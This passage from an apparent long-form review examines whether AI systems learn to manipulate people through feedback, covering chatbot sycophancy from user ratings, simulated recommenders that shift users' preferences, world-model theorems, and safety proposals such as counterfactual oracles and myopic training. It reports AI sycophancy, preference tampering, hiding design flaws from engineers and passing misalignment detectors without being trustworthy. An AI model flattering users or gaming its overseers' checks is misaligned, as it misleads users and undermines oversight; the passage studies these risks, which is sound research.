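OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company trusted the users' reactions and released the update. The trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that had helped to train the model, so it was poorly suited to showing that such ratings had skewed the model's behaviour. Hyman had the same problem as a young palm reader, when he took his clients' praise as proof that palmistry worked.

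This is the clearest case of user ratings having a bad effect on a widely used chatbot, but it wasn't a controlled experiment. OpenAI changed the model's memory and training data when it added the new reward, and it published no comparison of versions with and without that reward. It describes its explanation as an early assessment. Its account doesn't show that the model singled out vulnerable people, as the chatbot in the therapy experiment did. The company says memories of earlier conversations made the sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence that they did so in general.

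### Whether ratings turn chatbots into cold readers

Some critics believe that training on human ratings has turned chatbots into mechanical psychics. Raters judge whole answers, often without the time or expertise to check the facts, so they reward answers that sound confident and personal. On this view, the training favors Barnum statements and the other safe guesses that cold readers use, and users mistake the result for intelligence.

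This argument combines two claims. The first is that ratings select for answers that validate the user, which researchers can test. The second is that chatbots have no intelligence and only seem to because users read it into their answers. Chatbots' later abilities have refuted the second claim. Language models now write working software and prove new theorems, and flattery cannot get a faulty proof past a proof-checking program. But a system that can prove theorems may still flatter its users, so the claim about ratings must be assessed separately.

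There is some evidence for this besides the reward models that preferred agreement. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes a test by Cheng and colleagues of 11 models, which in 48 per cent of cases supported whichever side of a moral conflict the user took. A fortune-teller could please a husband and wife in the same way, by telling each separately that they were right. Cheng and colleagues also found that the datasets of rated answers used for training rewarded this kind of support.

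A friendly tone can also make a chatbot less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), training for warmth increased wrong answers by about 7.6 percentage points on ordinary questions, and by about 11 points when the user also stated a belief. Because the researchers chose warmth as the goal, the study shows what can happen if people's ratings favour warmth, but doesn't establish that they do.

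The best evidence against the claim comes from *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026), which tested three small open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. The models were trained first to predict text, then on example answers, and finally on people's preferences between answers. Yang and colleagues gave each copy three tests of sycophancy, so there were nine comparisons between the last two stages. In all nine, the copy from before preference training scored at least 92 per cent as high as the copy from after it. Preference training raised the score in only four, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

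So these models learned most of their sycophancy before preference training. They may still have learned some of it indirectly from ratings, because larger chatbots that had gone through preference training wrote many of the example answers. The preferred answers in the training data were also more sycophantic on average than the rejected ones, at least by the researchers' measure of the models' internal activity. The small effect of preference training is consistent with the calculation by Shapira and colleagues, in which such training can either increase or reduce sycophancy.

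The experiment also didn't test what happens when a company, as OpenAI did, trains a chatbot on its own users' ratings. The three models learned from other people's collections of preferred and rejected answers.

Sycophancy is also different from a Barnum statement. A chatbot that agrees with a user's mistake is responding to what he said, whereas "you are critical of yourself" works on somebody who has said nothing. To test directly whether preference training selects for Barnum statements, researchers could ask people for personal advice questions and have the same model answer them before and after the training. Each person would then try to pick out the answer to his own question from answers to other people's similar questions, with all the obvious details removed. If the training does select for Barnum statements, people should like the answers given after it more but find their own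 harder to identify.

### Learning from clicks alone

Every chatbot described so far was trained on a vast amount of text about people before anyone rated its answers. Recommender systems, which choose the articles or videos a website shows its users, can start with far less information. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) describes a simulated recommender that started with no information about people and could observe only clicks.

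The program recommended 30 political articles to each simulated user, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. It kept six numbers for each user: how many articles it had recommended from each source, and how many of those the user had clicked. Its data did not include the articles' content or the fact that left and right were opposites.

Each user had a probability of clicking on articles from each source. For a strongly left-wing user, these started at 40 per cent for left-wing articles and 10 per cent for the others. The researchers added a rule that showing him right-wing articles raised his probability of clicking on left-wing ones, up to 75 per cent. They based the rule on studies in which exposure to opposing views on social media increased polarisation.

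The program used Q-learning, a standard model-free method. For each combination of the six numbers, it estimated how many clicks each choice of source would eventually lead to and corrected the estimates by trial and error over many simulated users.

The system learned a strategy with three phases. With left-wing users, it began mostly with left-wing and centrist articles, and their clicks showed which side they were on. It then recommended mainly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked. In the second half it switched to left-wing articles, which they now clicked more often than they would have at the start. It did the reverse with right-wing users. With centrists, whose preferences it could not shift, it recommended what they already liked.

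A simplified calculation shows why the middle phase increases total clicks. Suppose the strongly left-wing user starts with a 40 per cent chance of clicking on a left-wing article, and each right-wing article he sees raises that chance by 3 percentage points. If the program shows him 30 left-wing articles, he clicks on 12 on average. If it shows him ten right-wing articles first, he clicks on only one of those on average, but his chance of clicking on a left-wing article rises to 70 per cent. He then clicks on an average of 14 of the remaining 20 articles, for a total of 15.

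Kasirzadeh and Evans call this user tampering. By their definition, a system exploits it if the same training would have produced different recommendations in a world where recommendations didn't affect people's preferences. The definition doesn't require intentions or beliefs, so it can apply to a program that has neither.

The program used the same strategy on users it had not encountered in training, including some with more extreme views, so it had not just memorized particular people. Its estimates contained a crude general model, learned from clicks, of how these users react, and it used the six numbers to choose which way to push each one.

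But the program could discover only what the researchers had put into the simulation, which included a simple way to change people's preferences. Real users also read other websites, talk to friends and get bored. Another simulated recommender got about as many clicks by choosing sources at random for the first ten articles and then sticking with the most successful one. Manipulation therefore brought little advantage, but the program learned it every time the researchers repeated the training.

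Carroll, Dragan and colleagues simulated a different way for preferences to change in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). A recommender trained to maximise long-term engagement again shifted its users' preferences, this time towards the same narrow set. A recommender that considered only the next click had a weaker version of the same effect, so preferences can drift even when training doesn't reward a system for planning to change them. In 2022, nobody had measured how much manipulation of this kind real recommenders cause.

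## Whether feedback can stand in for a model

One of those simulated recommenders started with no information about people and still learned from clicks how to change their preferences. This suggests the general claim that a system that starts with no model of people can, with enough feedback from them, successfully manipulate the same share of targets as a system that had a model from the start.

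The claim could be true because feedback makes a model unnecessary, or because feedback lets the system build one. Suppose an umbrella seller arrives in a town without knowing what anybody there wants. He can make sales by lowering his price until each customer nods, without learning anything about his customers. But if he notices after a week that commuters pay more in the evening, he has built a generic model and can raise his price before the next commuter reacts.

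The difference matters to anyone who wants to prevent manipulation by keeping models of people out of a system. If feedback makes a model unnecessary, a system could manipulate people very well without containing a model for an inspector to find. If feedback lets the system build a model, leaving one out at the start only delays the problem, but an inspector who checks again later might find the model.

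### Every good regulator

A theorem seems to rule out success without a model. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) set out to show that making a model was compulsory, although engineers had treated it as optional. A regulator is anything that acts on a system to control what happens, such as the control tower at an airport. They measure its success by how predictable the outcomes are, so a perfect regulator always produces the same outcome.

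The proof starts with a regulator that, in the same state of the system, sometimes acts in a way that leads to outcome A and sometimes in a way that leads to B. It could make the outcomes more predictable by always choosing whichever of the two is already more common. So if a regulator has made the outcomes as predictable as possible, all the actions it uses in a given state must lead to the same outcome. Varying between those actions gains nothing, so the simplest such regulator uses only one of them, and the state of the system determines what it does. Conant and Ashby call this regulator a model because each event in the system corresponds to one of its actions.

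In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), John Wentworth calls this notion of a model "rather silly". A regulator that only passes on whatever it receives would qualify, however complicated the system, and so would one that does the same thing in every state. A beggar who says "God bless you" to everybody would therefore count as a model of each passer-by.

The proof also assumes that the regulator can see the state of the system, but a manipulator can't see what his target believes. And outcomes can be predictable without being good, as when every customer refuses a salesman.

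Conant and Ashby's remarks on feedback, which are more useful here than their theorem, distinguish regulators that respond to errors from regulators that respond to the causes of errors. When a cow's blood cools, her brain makes her body generate more heat, but nerves in her skin detect cold air earlier, so her body can respond before her blood cools. Similarly, a swindler who changes his story when the victim looks suspicious is responding to a mistake he has already made. If he had known that the victim distrusts banks, he would not have mentioned a bank. Feedback alone therefore leads to some mistakes that a model would have prevented, and the swindler's success depends heavily on whether the victim forgives them.

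### When a regulator really needs a model

Wentworth also works out conditions under which a regulator does have to store a model. For example, a medium's assistant might chat to clients in the waiting room and then pass her a note. He doesn't know whether a client will want to hear about love, money or health, but the medium will find out later. The shortest note that always lets her give the best possible reading contains everything he learned that could matter to any of these subjects, and nothing else. Wentworth proves that such a note is equivalent to a list of everything that might be true of the client, with the probability of each given what the assistant heard.

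This requires the later tasks to be varied enough that any difference in those probabilities changes the best reading in at least one task. If every client only wanted to know about money, the assistant could leave out the rest. The pair have to keep a model because they don't know in advance what they will need it for.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a version that covers every successful regulator, but they use a much weaker notion of having a model. If a device can keep things within an acceptable range, an observer can consistently describe it as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them. These beliefs may be trivial. For example, an observer can say that a doorstop always believes the door is in a position where it will stay open. The description also fits a detective who eliminates suspects, and her beliefs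 change with the evidence. Virgo and colleagues stress that the observer chooses the description. Since the theorem covers even a doorstop, which predicts nothing, it can't show that a manipulator has a model in the sense used here.

### What an agent's choices reveal

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a stronger result, that an agent must have learned an approximate world model if it does reasonably well, compared with the best possible agent, at many different goals made up of a sequence of steps. One such goal is getting a stranger to reply, then to give a telephone number, then to meet. A world model here means the probability that each action in each situation will lead to each possible next situation. The proof is a method for estimating these probabilities from the agent's choices.

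Suppose a researcher wants to know how often customers accept a free sample. She gives the agent a goal that requires offering 100 samples and can be achieved in either of two ways, by getting at most *k* acceptances or by getting more than *k*. The agent's first move commits it to one of these. If customers accept 30 per cent of the time, a perfect agent will choose "more than *k*" when *k* is 29 or lower, and "at most *k*" when *k* is 30 or higher. By varying *k*, the researcher can find where the agent switches and infer the probability without looking inside the agent.

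The error in a probability *p* that she recovers this way is at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

where *n* is the largest number of steps in the agent's goals and δ measures how far it falls short of the best possible success rate. For a probability of 30 per cent and goals of 100 steps, a perfect agent gives an error of at most 6.5 percentage points. An agent that succeeds half as often as the best possible one gives at most 9.2.

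Agents that look only one step ahead are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is perfect at goals it must achieve with its next move, but has no particular skill at longer ones, its choices put no limits on any individual probability. Such an agent only has to rank its moves. Somebody who always chooses a compliment over an insult may know that compliments work better, but his choice doesn't show whether they work 90 per cent of the time or 9 per cent.

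A flatterer who relies on feedback still learns something about the world. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculate how much information about the world the best strategy for a single goal contains. With *n* situations, *m* actions and no prior knowledge of the world, it contains *n* log₂ *m* bits. The calculation covers strategies that depend only on the current situation and involve no randomness. If the flatterer can tell eight moods apart and has 16 compliments, he needs 8 × 4 = 32 bits to know the best compliment for each mood. Those 32 bits don't include which compliment is second best, so if the best one stops working, he has to start again.

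### How far the theorem reaches

Richens and colleagues assume that the agent can see everything relevant about its situation. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their situation and to agents that choose partly at random. Random choice weakens the result, because an agent that tosses a coin at every either-or goal can achieve half the best success rate and reveal nothing. Cifuentes therefore requires agents to do better than half.

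Cifuentes also points out that the goals in the proof concern the true state of the world. If an agent can't observe anything and its goals concern only its observations, it can be perfect without knowing anything about the world. This suggests that a swindler who cares only about payments may have to predict when people will pay, but not what they believe when they pay.

Other assumptions fit people less well. The rules of the agent's world must stay the same, and the agent must always be able to get from any situation to any other. But someone who has discovered a fraud doesn't go back to trusting the swindler. Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, prove a similar result for agents that can see only part of their world but can start again. A swindler can start again only with someone new, so over many restarts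 he learns a model of people in general, which may be a poor guide to the next person.

The theorem also requires the agent to be competent at all the goals. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) shows that if an agent falls short on some of them, its behaviour may fit more than one model of the world, and an observer can't tell which is right. In practice, partial competence can still be informative. When Richens and colleagues tested their method in a random artificial world with 20 situations and five actions, it recovered the probabilities with a small average error, even though their agents failed completely at some goals.

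*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) reports an experiment with a simulated two-jointed arm that learned by trial and error, without a model, to reach just four positions. The researchers used what the arm had learned to recover a model of how it moves, then used that model to train near-perfect behaviour on three tasks. Better-performing arms also tended to contain better models. However, an arm obeys a few simple laws, and nobody has done the same with a system trained on people.

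These results support the view that feedback lets a system build a model, but they don't show that the system uses it. Richens and colleagues say they have proved only that the agent's choices encode a world model, not that the agent plans with it.

### A thermostat, a flatterer and a long con

The two main theorems give quite different results for three simple cases.

| | Conant and Ashby | Richens and colleagues |
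|---|---|---|
| **A thermostat** that turns on the heating below 19°C | A model, because the temperature determines what it does | Theorem doesn't apply: it can't pursue varied goals |
| **A flatterer** who picks the compliment likeliest to get a smile at once | A model, if he always gives the same compliment for the same mood | Exception applies: he only has to rank his compliments |
| **A con artist** who can spend weeks working towards a payment, a password or a vote, as required | A model, if the victim's state determines the next move | Must have a predictive model, if he is good enough at all of these goals |

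Conant and Ashby's theorem puts cold reading, scripted cons and manipulation by live feedback in the same class, so it can't show whether feedback can replace a model. The theorem by Richens and colleagues separates them, but a long con doesn't necessarily require a model. A forced worker who pastes lines from a romance script for six weeks has one goal and one way of reaching it, and nothing in the theorem implies that he can predict his victim. The simulated recommender also planned across 30 articles, but its only goal was clicks. A con artist must have a model if he can be given different goals, such as getting a password or getting a vote, and does well at each.

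Real con artists may also succeed too rarely for the theorem to imply much. If a con artist achieved only 1 per cent of the best possible success rate, the formula would allow an error of 65 percentage points for the same 30 per cent probability.

### What trial and error costs

The theorems describe agents that are already competent and don't cover how many times they failed before becoming competent. A simple calculation shows how much an agent can lose through those failures.

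Suppose a swindler has 1,000 possible approaches to a victim, exactly one of which will work. After each failure, there is a 20 per cent chance that he leaves for good. She knows nothing about people, so she tries the approaches in random order without repeating any. The right approach is equally likely to be in any position, and he is still there for the first attempt with certainty, for the second with a probability of 0.8, for the third with 0.8², and so on. Her chance of success is

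1/1,000 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + …) ≈ 1/1,000 × 5 = 0.5%

Suppose she knows enough about people to narrow the 1,000 approaches down to ten. The sum then stops after ten terms, and her chance of success is 45 per cent. How much this knowledge helps her depends on the victim's patience.

| Chance that he leaves after a failure | Success with 1,000 approaches | Success with ten |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2% | 20% |
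| 20% | 0.5% | 45% |
| 1% | 10% | 96% |

If he never left, she would succeed either way, though ignorance would cost her about 500 attempts on average instead of five or six.

More informative reactions make up for much of her ignorance. In the calculation so far, a failure rules out only the approach that failed. If each reaction instead showed her which half of the remaining approaches contained the right one, as when a cold reader brings up several worries at once, ten reactions would be enough, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. This matches the result by Harwood and colleagues, in which knowing the best of 1,000 actions is worth about ten bits for each situation. Even if each question carried a 20 per cent risk of losing him, she would get through all ten 11 per cent of the time, more than 20 times the success rate of blind trial. With a 2 per cent risk, she would get through them 82 per cent of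 the time.

But someone has to know which approaches belong together. A fortune-teller who sees her client stiffen at the word "money" can drop everything about love and health only because she knows which remarks are about money. To a system with no knowledge of people, the 1,000 approaches are unrelated, and a frown at one gives no information about the rest. The system would first have to learn which approaches tend to succeed or fail together. That knowledge is already a generic model, so the kind of feedback that best makes up for a missing model depends on having part of one.

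Feedback must also come often enough. Suppose a con has five stages, with ten options at each stage and only one that works. If the swindler can judge her choices only by whether the victim pays at the end, she has 100,000 combinations to try. If his reaction at each stage shows whether her choice worked, she needs at most 50 attempts. In a real con, she gets feedback before any payment, such as whether he replies, gives his telephone number or asks about the investment.

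She can also spread the failures over many people. If one of 1,000 approaches works on everybody, she can try a different one on each new person and will find it within 1,000 people, however impatient they are. If the right approach works on only one person in ten, she must try each approach on 29 people to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the right one succeed at least once, which takes 29,000 people in all. A swindler with a million addresses would use 3 per cent of her list this way, and could then expect about 97,000 victims from the rest.

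This works less well if people differ. Suppose there are five equally common kinds of people, and each kind has its own right approach, which again works one time in ten. Any approach then works on at most one person in 50, and she needs about 149,000 people to test all 1,000 approaches as thoroughly as before. Afterwards she will still use the wrong approach on most people, unless she finds a sign that tells the kinds apart, as the chatbot trained on simulated ratings did with favourite colours.

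Whether feedback can make up for a missing model therefore depends on what the influencer already knows, how much each reaction reveals, how damaging a failure is and how many people there are to try. Feedback falls far short with a single stranger who may walk away, where a swindler with a model would succeed 45 per cent of the time and one without a model 0.5 per cent. It can nearly make up for the model when there are a million similar people to try, but by the time the swindler has worked through her 29,000 failures, she has built a small generic model from feedback.

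Reacting to feedback is enough, without a model of the target, when the target's behaviour guides each step and mistakes have no consequences, as with Clever Hans. Few manipulators have targets who will wait that patiently for the right answer.

### What language models hold about their users

Language models receive feedback from hundreds of millions of people, but they are hard to use as a test of whether feedback can stand in for a model, because they already contain a good deal of information about people, including the person they are talking to. The probes that Chen and colleagues trained are some evidence of this, although the text of the conversations revealed nearly as much as the probes did.

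Garg proposes judging such results by comparing a probe with a floor and a ceiling. The floor is how well one can predict the attribute from something simple, such as the words alone, and the ceiling is how well one could predict it from everything the model received. If the floor is 94 per cent and the ceiling 98, a probe that scores 96 adds only two points to the floor, half of what there was to add. Garg applied a floor based on the text to four well-known claims about what language models represent. Some of the claims held up, but the text alone largely explained others.

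*Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2025) later followed these representations through a conversation, testing probes when users introduced themselves and again after one, three and six more rounds. Some users stated their age, gender or race, and others only gave hints that fitted a stereotype. The models formed a representation of the user in both cases, so part of that representation may be a guess based on a stereotype.

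Holmov and colleagues found that probes trained on such planted hints work badly elsewhere. When predicting what a model would answer about its user, these probes scored 0.98 or 0.99 (1 is perfect) in conversations with planted hints, but only about 0.4 in ordinary conversations. Probes trained on ordinary conversations scored about 0.7 there.

Their method also gives better evidence than probes do that the information about the user is separable from the text. They used two copies of the same model. One received the conversation, and the other received only a multiple-choice question about the user and 128 numbers extracted from the first copy. They trained the link between the copies until the second gave nearly the same answers as the first. Because the second copy never received the conversation, whatever it got right about that particular user had to come from the numbers. Changing these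 numbers was also much more effective than making a change of the same size to the model's whole internal state, which changed Llama-3.1-8B's answer only 21 per cent of the time.

These experiments mostly measure what a model would say about its user, which may be wrong. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) checked models against the facts, using real people's conversations. Kimi K2.6, a large reasoning model, guessed each user's characteristics. It beat always guessing the most common group only for gender and English proficiency. For education it scored 33.0, while random guessing scores 33.3. Probes on two smaller models did better. In some of the later layers, they beat both random guessing and always guessing the most common group, except that one model's probes failed on education in one of the two datasets.

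Language models form a model of each user, but for real people these models can lack detail and be inaccurate. Language models can still persuade people without a detailed model of them. In the game designed by Moore and colleagues, o3 persuaded many human targets while asking them almost nothing.

### Why language models can't test the claim

A language model has learned from an enormous amount of human writing, including advertisements, love letters, sermons and accounts of fraud. Its success in persuading a stranger without any information about him therefore can't show that feedback can replace a model, or that neither is needed. In the terms of the calculation, it starts with the ten approaches that are likely to work, with the ones about money already identified, rather than with 1,000 unrelated approaches.

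Removing the model of the individual user would not change this. Even if researchers started every conversation afresh, deleted all notes about the user and erased the numbers that Holmov and colleagues found, the system would still contain the general knowledge that lonely people like company and that most people dislike being called stupid. Training on ratings has the same limitation, since a chatbot can write encouraging sentences before it receives any ratings.

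Systems that learn only from clicks or payments come closer, since they can start without any human text, but so far experiments with them have used simulated people. Even with real people, the researchers would have to decide what the system can do to them. If they gave it 1,000 messages to choose from, the messages would contain the researchers' own knowledge of people. If they let it combine letters at random, it would start without that help, but almost everyone would leave before it produced a word.

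## AI systems built without models of people

Some AI systems learn without any human text. AlphaGo Zero became a superhuman Go player by playing against itself, so it did not need to know anything about people. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant ask researchers to look for ways to build much more capable systems, such as advanced engineers, that also lack models of people. One of their reasons is that such systems would be worse at manipulating us.

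### The argument for leaving people out

Their argument about manipulation has three premises:

1. Deceiving or manipulating people is much easier with a good psychological model of them, which helps a system predict their mistakes and reactions.
2. A system that models people accurately is close in design to one that uses the model to manipulate them.
3. The developers of the first very capable system may make mistakes, and so build something slightly different from what they intended.

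If all three are true, keeping models of people out of an AI system lowers the risk, because a small mistake is then less likely to produce a system that manipulates people. Kumar and Garrabrant write that such a model makes manipulation "easier", not that manipulation requires one, and they don't consider their arguments decisive.

They also think people could check such a system's work more reliably. Suppose an AI designs a city's transport network and the planners like the result. If the AI knows about transport but not about planners, the design is probably good. If it also has a model of what planners approve of, the design may suit their taste more than the city's needs.

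Garrabrant later shifted his emphasis, in a discussion with Google DeepMind researcher Rohin Shah, to what an inspector could learn by looking inside a system. He thinks inspectors might, with enough work, learn to tell a system's thoughts about physics from its thoughts about people. He has little hope that they could tell honest thoughts about people from manipulative ones, so he would rather ban both.

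### Operators as a feedback channel

An AI that knows only engineering can still learn to manipulate the people who accept, reject and correct its work. Suppose an AI has learned to design bridges from physics simulations alone, and engineers check its designs. They want sound bridges but can only reward designs that look sound to them. If they spot a weak beam when the report includes a full table of loads but miss it when the table is shorter, training on their decisions will favour short tables, even if the AI doesn't know that engineers exist. This is manipulation under the definition used here, which doesn't require intention, but an inspector who searched the AI for thoughts about people would not find any.

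The bridge-designing AI can learn only tricks it can produce by accident. If it outputs only drawings and tables, it may learn which flaws engineers overlook, but it won't learn how to talk a guard into unlocking a door.

Kumar and Garrabrant foresaw part of this objection. People reject a design when they find a flaw in it, then debug the system, and over many repetitions this favours systems whose flaws people don't notice. But Kumar and Garrabrant think this pressure is weaker than the pressure inside a system that uses a model of people to search for designs they will approve.

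Whether it is weak enough depends partly on the number of rounds. Suppose two in seven of the bridge AI's designs (29 per cent) have a hidden flaw at the start. The engineers accept 90 per cent of the flawed designs, which look cheaper, and 80 per cent of the sound ones. If each round of corrections changes the mix in proportion to these rates, the ratio of flawed to sound designs grows by an eighth every round. The flawed share reaches 57 per cent after ten rounds and 99 per cent after fifty. A team that debugs by hand might stop after ten rounds, but automated training can run for thousands. If the engineers accepted sound designs more often than flawed ones, the same process would make the AI safer.

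What people do when a system fails a check also matters. A 2025 post, *validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, describes a hypothetical developer with many ideas for training a trustworthy AI, one in ten of which works. She has a test that 90 per cent of trustworthy AIs pass and 90 per cent of untrustworthy ones fail. If she discards every AI that fails and tries another idea at random, she will need five or six attempts on average, and the AI that finally passes has a 50 per cent chance of being trustworthy. If she instead trains an AI to pass the test, she may teach it only to pass, and the chance that it is trustworthy probably stays near 10 per cent.

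This supports Kumar and Garrabrant, provided that people use audits only to discard systems. In practice, developers learn from each failure and choose their next idea accordingly. As one reader of the post objected, their ideas may also succeed or fail together, in which case trying another helps less. A reply, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that some checks are better held in reserve and others used in training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives some reason to be cautious about training on checks for deception, since it says that training models to give true answers can backfire by rewarding subtler deception.

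Detailed feedback makes the problem worse, because the most useful corrections will often reveal the most about what the engineers check. A bare rejection gives the AI at most one bit of information, while an explanation chosen from 1,000 equally likely ones gives about ten bits. If the engineers say "The third beam would crack in a high wind," they help the AI fix the beam, but they also reveal that they test for wind.

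Operators are also more forgiving than fraud victims, who may leave at the first mistake. Engineers who find a bad design usually assume it is a bug and try again. If they instead scrapped the system whenever they caught a hidden flaw, and had a 50% chance of catching each one, the system would get ten flawed designs past them only about one time in 1,000. But they would also scrap many honest systems, because a hidden flaw can be an ordinary mistake.

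Kumar and Garrabrant's reply is therefore convincing for a system that faces a few audits, gets little explanation and isn't kept in use after a serious failure, but much less convincing for one that developers train on operators' decisions every day.

### Whether people should oversee the reasoning

Shah thinks AI systems will have models of people and that researchers should work on making those systems safe. An AI could do countless things, but its users want very few of them. To pick out those few, it needs a lot of information about what its users want, so a really useful AI also knows a lot about people. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that even if a system could prove any theorem, it isn't obvious how people would use it to bring about a good future.

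Human oversight also teaches an AI about people, especially if the overseers judge its reasoning as well as its results. Whether a bridge stands up has little to do with psychology, but an engineer's comments on how the AI designed it reflect how engineers think. Shah accepted this point from Garrabrant. Using numbers he admitted were invented, Shah guessed that such comments might increase the information about people tenfold in a physics system, but by only 1 per cent in a marketing system, which would already contain a great deal of it.

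He still thinks the oversight is worth having. Without it, an AI must discover its own ways of reasoning, which people may not understand. Garrabrant agreed that this is a serious risk. He considers it a different kind of risk from manipulation, and wants researchers to work on both because he isn't satisfied with any existing plan. Shah considers the approach with human oversight more than a hundred times as likely to work as the one without it, though he too would rather see AI developed for physics and engineering than for sales.

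The bridge example supports Shah. Engineers who judge only the finished designs still give the AI feedback, and they are less likely to notice why its tables have become shorter.

Other critics doubt that modelling people is close to manipulating them. One asks whether a police analyst should avoid building a program that predicts which crimes will go unsolved, because it might be close to a program that commits the perfect crime. The prediction program can only print a probability, so it is harmless however accurately it models detectives. This is a good objection to the second premise as a general rule, but it has less force against an AI that can also make plans and send messages.

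In *Introducing LawZero*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposes a "Scientist AI" that would try to understand people, including what can harm them, but would be unable to act on that knowledge, much as a psychologist can study a sociopath without behaving like one. If this worked, the AI would have no goals of its own that could lead it to manipulate people. A swindler could still ask it which letter would work best on a widow, so its owners would have to control who used it and for what.

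### Whether a capable system would relearn manipulation

Some critics expect any sufficiently capable system to work out by itself how to manipulate people. They argue that if it can learn to repair a machine nobody has invented yet, it can also learn how people behave once that knowledge becomes useful. *Online Influence Campaigns* (2025) restates this view, describing psychological modelling and social manipulation as likely means to almost any goal an advanced system might have.

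This argument is about what would be useful to such a system, and it doesn't show how quickly the system could learn it. The system would need contact with people, and a clumsy first attempt might alert them. Shah finds it plausible that ignorance of people would make a somewhat superhuman system safer. He is much more afraid of relying on that ignorance with a vastly superhuman system, which might learn about people very quickly. The system would also get some information about people from its work. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that a transport network is for people to use, and that even an abstract puzzle reveals something about whoever set it.

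In a recent proposal that would withhold far less, *Here’s How To Stop AI From Manipulating Us*, the law professor Skladany wants lawmakers to ban research in behavioural economics and neuroscience from AI training data, including findings such as loss aversion, the tendency to mind losing £10 more than one enjoys gaining it. Skladany concedes that an AI might discover the same weaknesses from ordinary communication, but thinks this is no reason not to try.

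Even if material on manipulation were removed from its training data, an AI would probably discover the techniques, since it could still read nearly everything else that people write. Con men in the early twentieth century manipulated people without behavioural economics. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* describes early evidence that removing harmful material from training data works better against complex abilities, such as helping to develop weapons, than against simple ones, such as writing offensive text. Much everyday persuasion is simple in this sense, and examples of it are everywhere. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest training an AI in an artificial virtual world, which would keep out much more, but the resulting AI could not hold a conversation.

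### Rewarding answers that nobody reads

Other proposals don't limit what a system can know about people, but prevent their reactions from affecting its reward. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) apply this approach to an oracle, an AI that can only answer questions. They assume a worst case in which at least one possible answer would persuade people to release the oracle, and release would bring it the highest possible reward.

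Their "counterfactual oracle" works as follows:

1. Somebody asks a question that has a measurable answer, such as a company's profit next year.
2. The oracle answers, and a random process decides whether anyone may read the answer.
3. Usually people may read it. The oracle first gets a reward of zero and shuts down, so nothing they do afterwards can affect its reward.
4. Occasionally nobody may read it. An automatic system waits for the true figure and rewards the oracle according to how close it was.

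Only unread answers are rewarded, so the oracle does best by predicting what will happen if nobody reads its answer. Frightening, flattering or persuading a reader wouldn't increase its reward. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) gives the same explanation in terms of cause and effect. The world in which people read the answer doesn't affect the reward, so the oracle has no incentive to influence that world.

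Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody read a forecast, it had no effect. If people read it, the company made 70 per cent of its original profit plus 60 per cent of the forecast. A company that would otherwise make 6 therefore made 7.8 if people read a forecast of 6. The network's error on unread forecasts fell to zero, but the forecasts people read remained wrong.

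An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts would do best to announce a profit of 10.5 for the same company, because 70 per cent of 6 plus 60 per cent of 10.5 is 10.5. The forecast would be exactly right because announcing it had changed the profit. The counterfactual oracle is less accurate because it has no reason to influence the result.

People sometimes want to know what would happen if they never received the answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) gives the example of asking about future risks, where people hope the warning will prevent the disaster. This kind of answer is less useful to an investor who wants to know next year's actual profit, because acting on the answer could change that profit.

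The method is also slow and wasteful. If one answer in 100 goes unread, the oracle needs 100,000 questions to learn from 1,000 of them. Leaving a larger share unread speeds up learning but loses more answers. Someone who asks whether a medical treatment will work must be prepared to test it without seeing the answer. If an answer goes unread, people must not ask a second oracle the same question, because the first could then earn its reward by predicting how they react to the second one's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which answers go unread only in the imagined world the system uses for planning. People then lose no real answers, but the imagined world has to be accurate.

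### Limiting what an answer can say

Armstrong and O'Rourke also propose a "low-bandwidth oracle", which must choose from a list of answers that its operators consider safe, such as "yes" and "no". An oracle limited to one-word answers can't write a persuasive speech. But people read all its answers, so it can still make a prediction come true. If it predicts that a share will rise, investors may buy it and push up the price.

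Several safe answers may add up to a dangerous one. Suppose the operators trust any message of up to five bits, which allows 32 different answers, but their question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs ten bits. They could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second half. But if they can't check the first half before getting the second, both oracles would benefit from giving halves that together persuade people to release them. The operators therefore have to break the question into parts they can check one at a time, which isn't always possible.

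Short answers also leave readers to supply the meaning, as Garfinkel's subjects did when they were given random yeses and noes. An oracle that chose its answers could use this to steer people.

### Giving no credit for later effects

An AI that works with the same people for weeks could also learn to influence their later feedback. Suppose the AI loses one point for wasting time when it flatters an operator on Monday, but gains three points on Friday because the flattery has made him more lenient. Ordinary reinforcement learning includes both effects, so it rewards the flattery with a net gain of two points. Myopic training includes only the reward for the current step, so it discourages the flattery.

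A completely short-sighted AI would have trouble with any task that takes planning. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds an overseer's opinion of how useful each step will be later, given without waiting to see how the step turns out. The AI can then learn long plans, but only if the overseer understands why each step helps.

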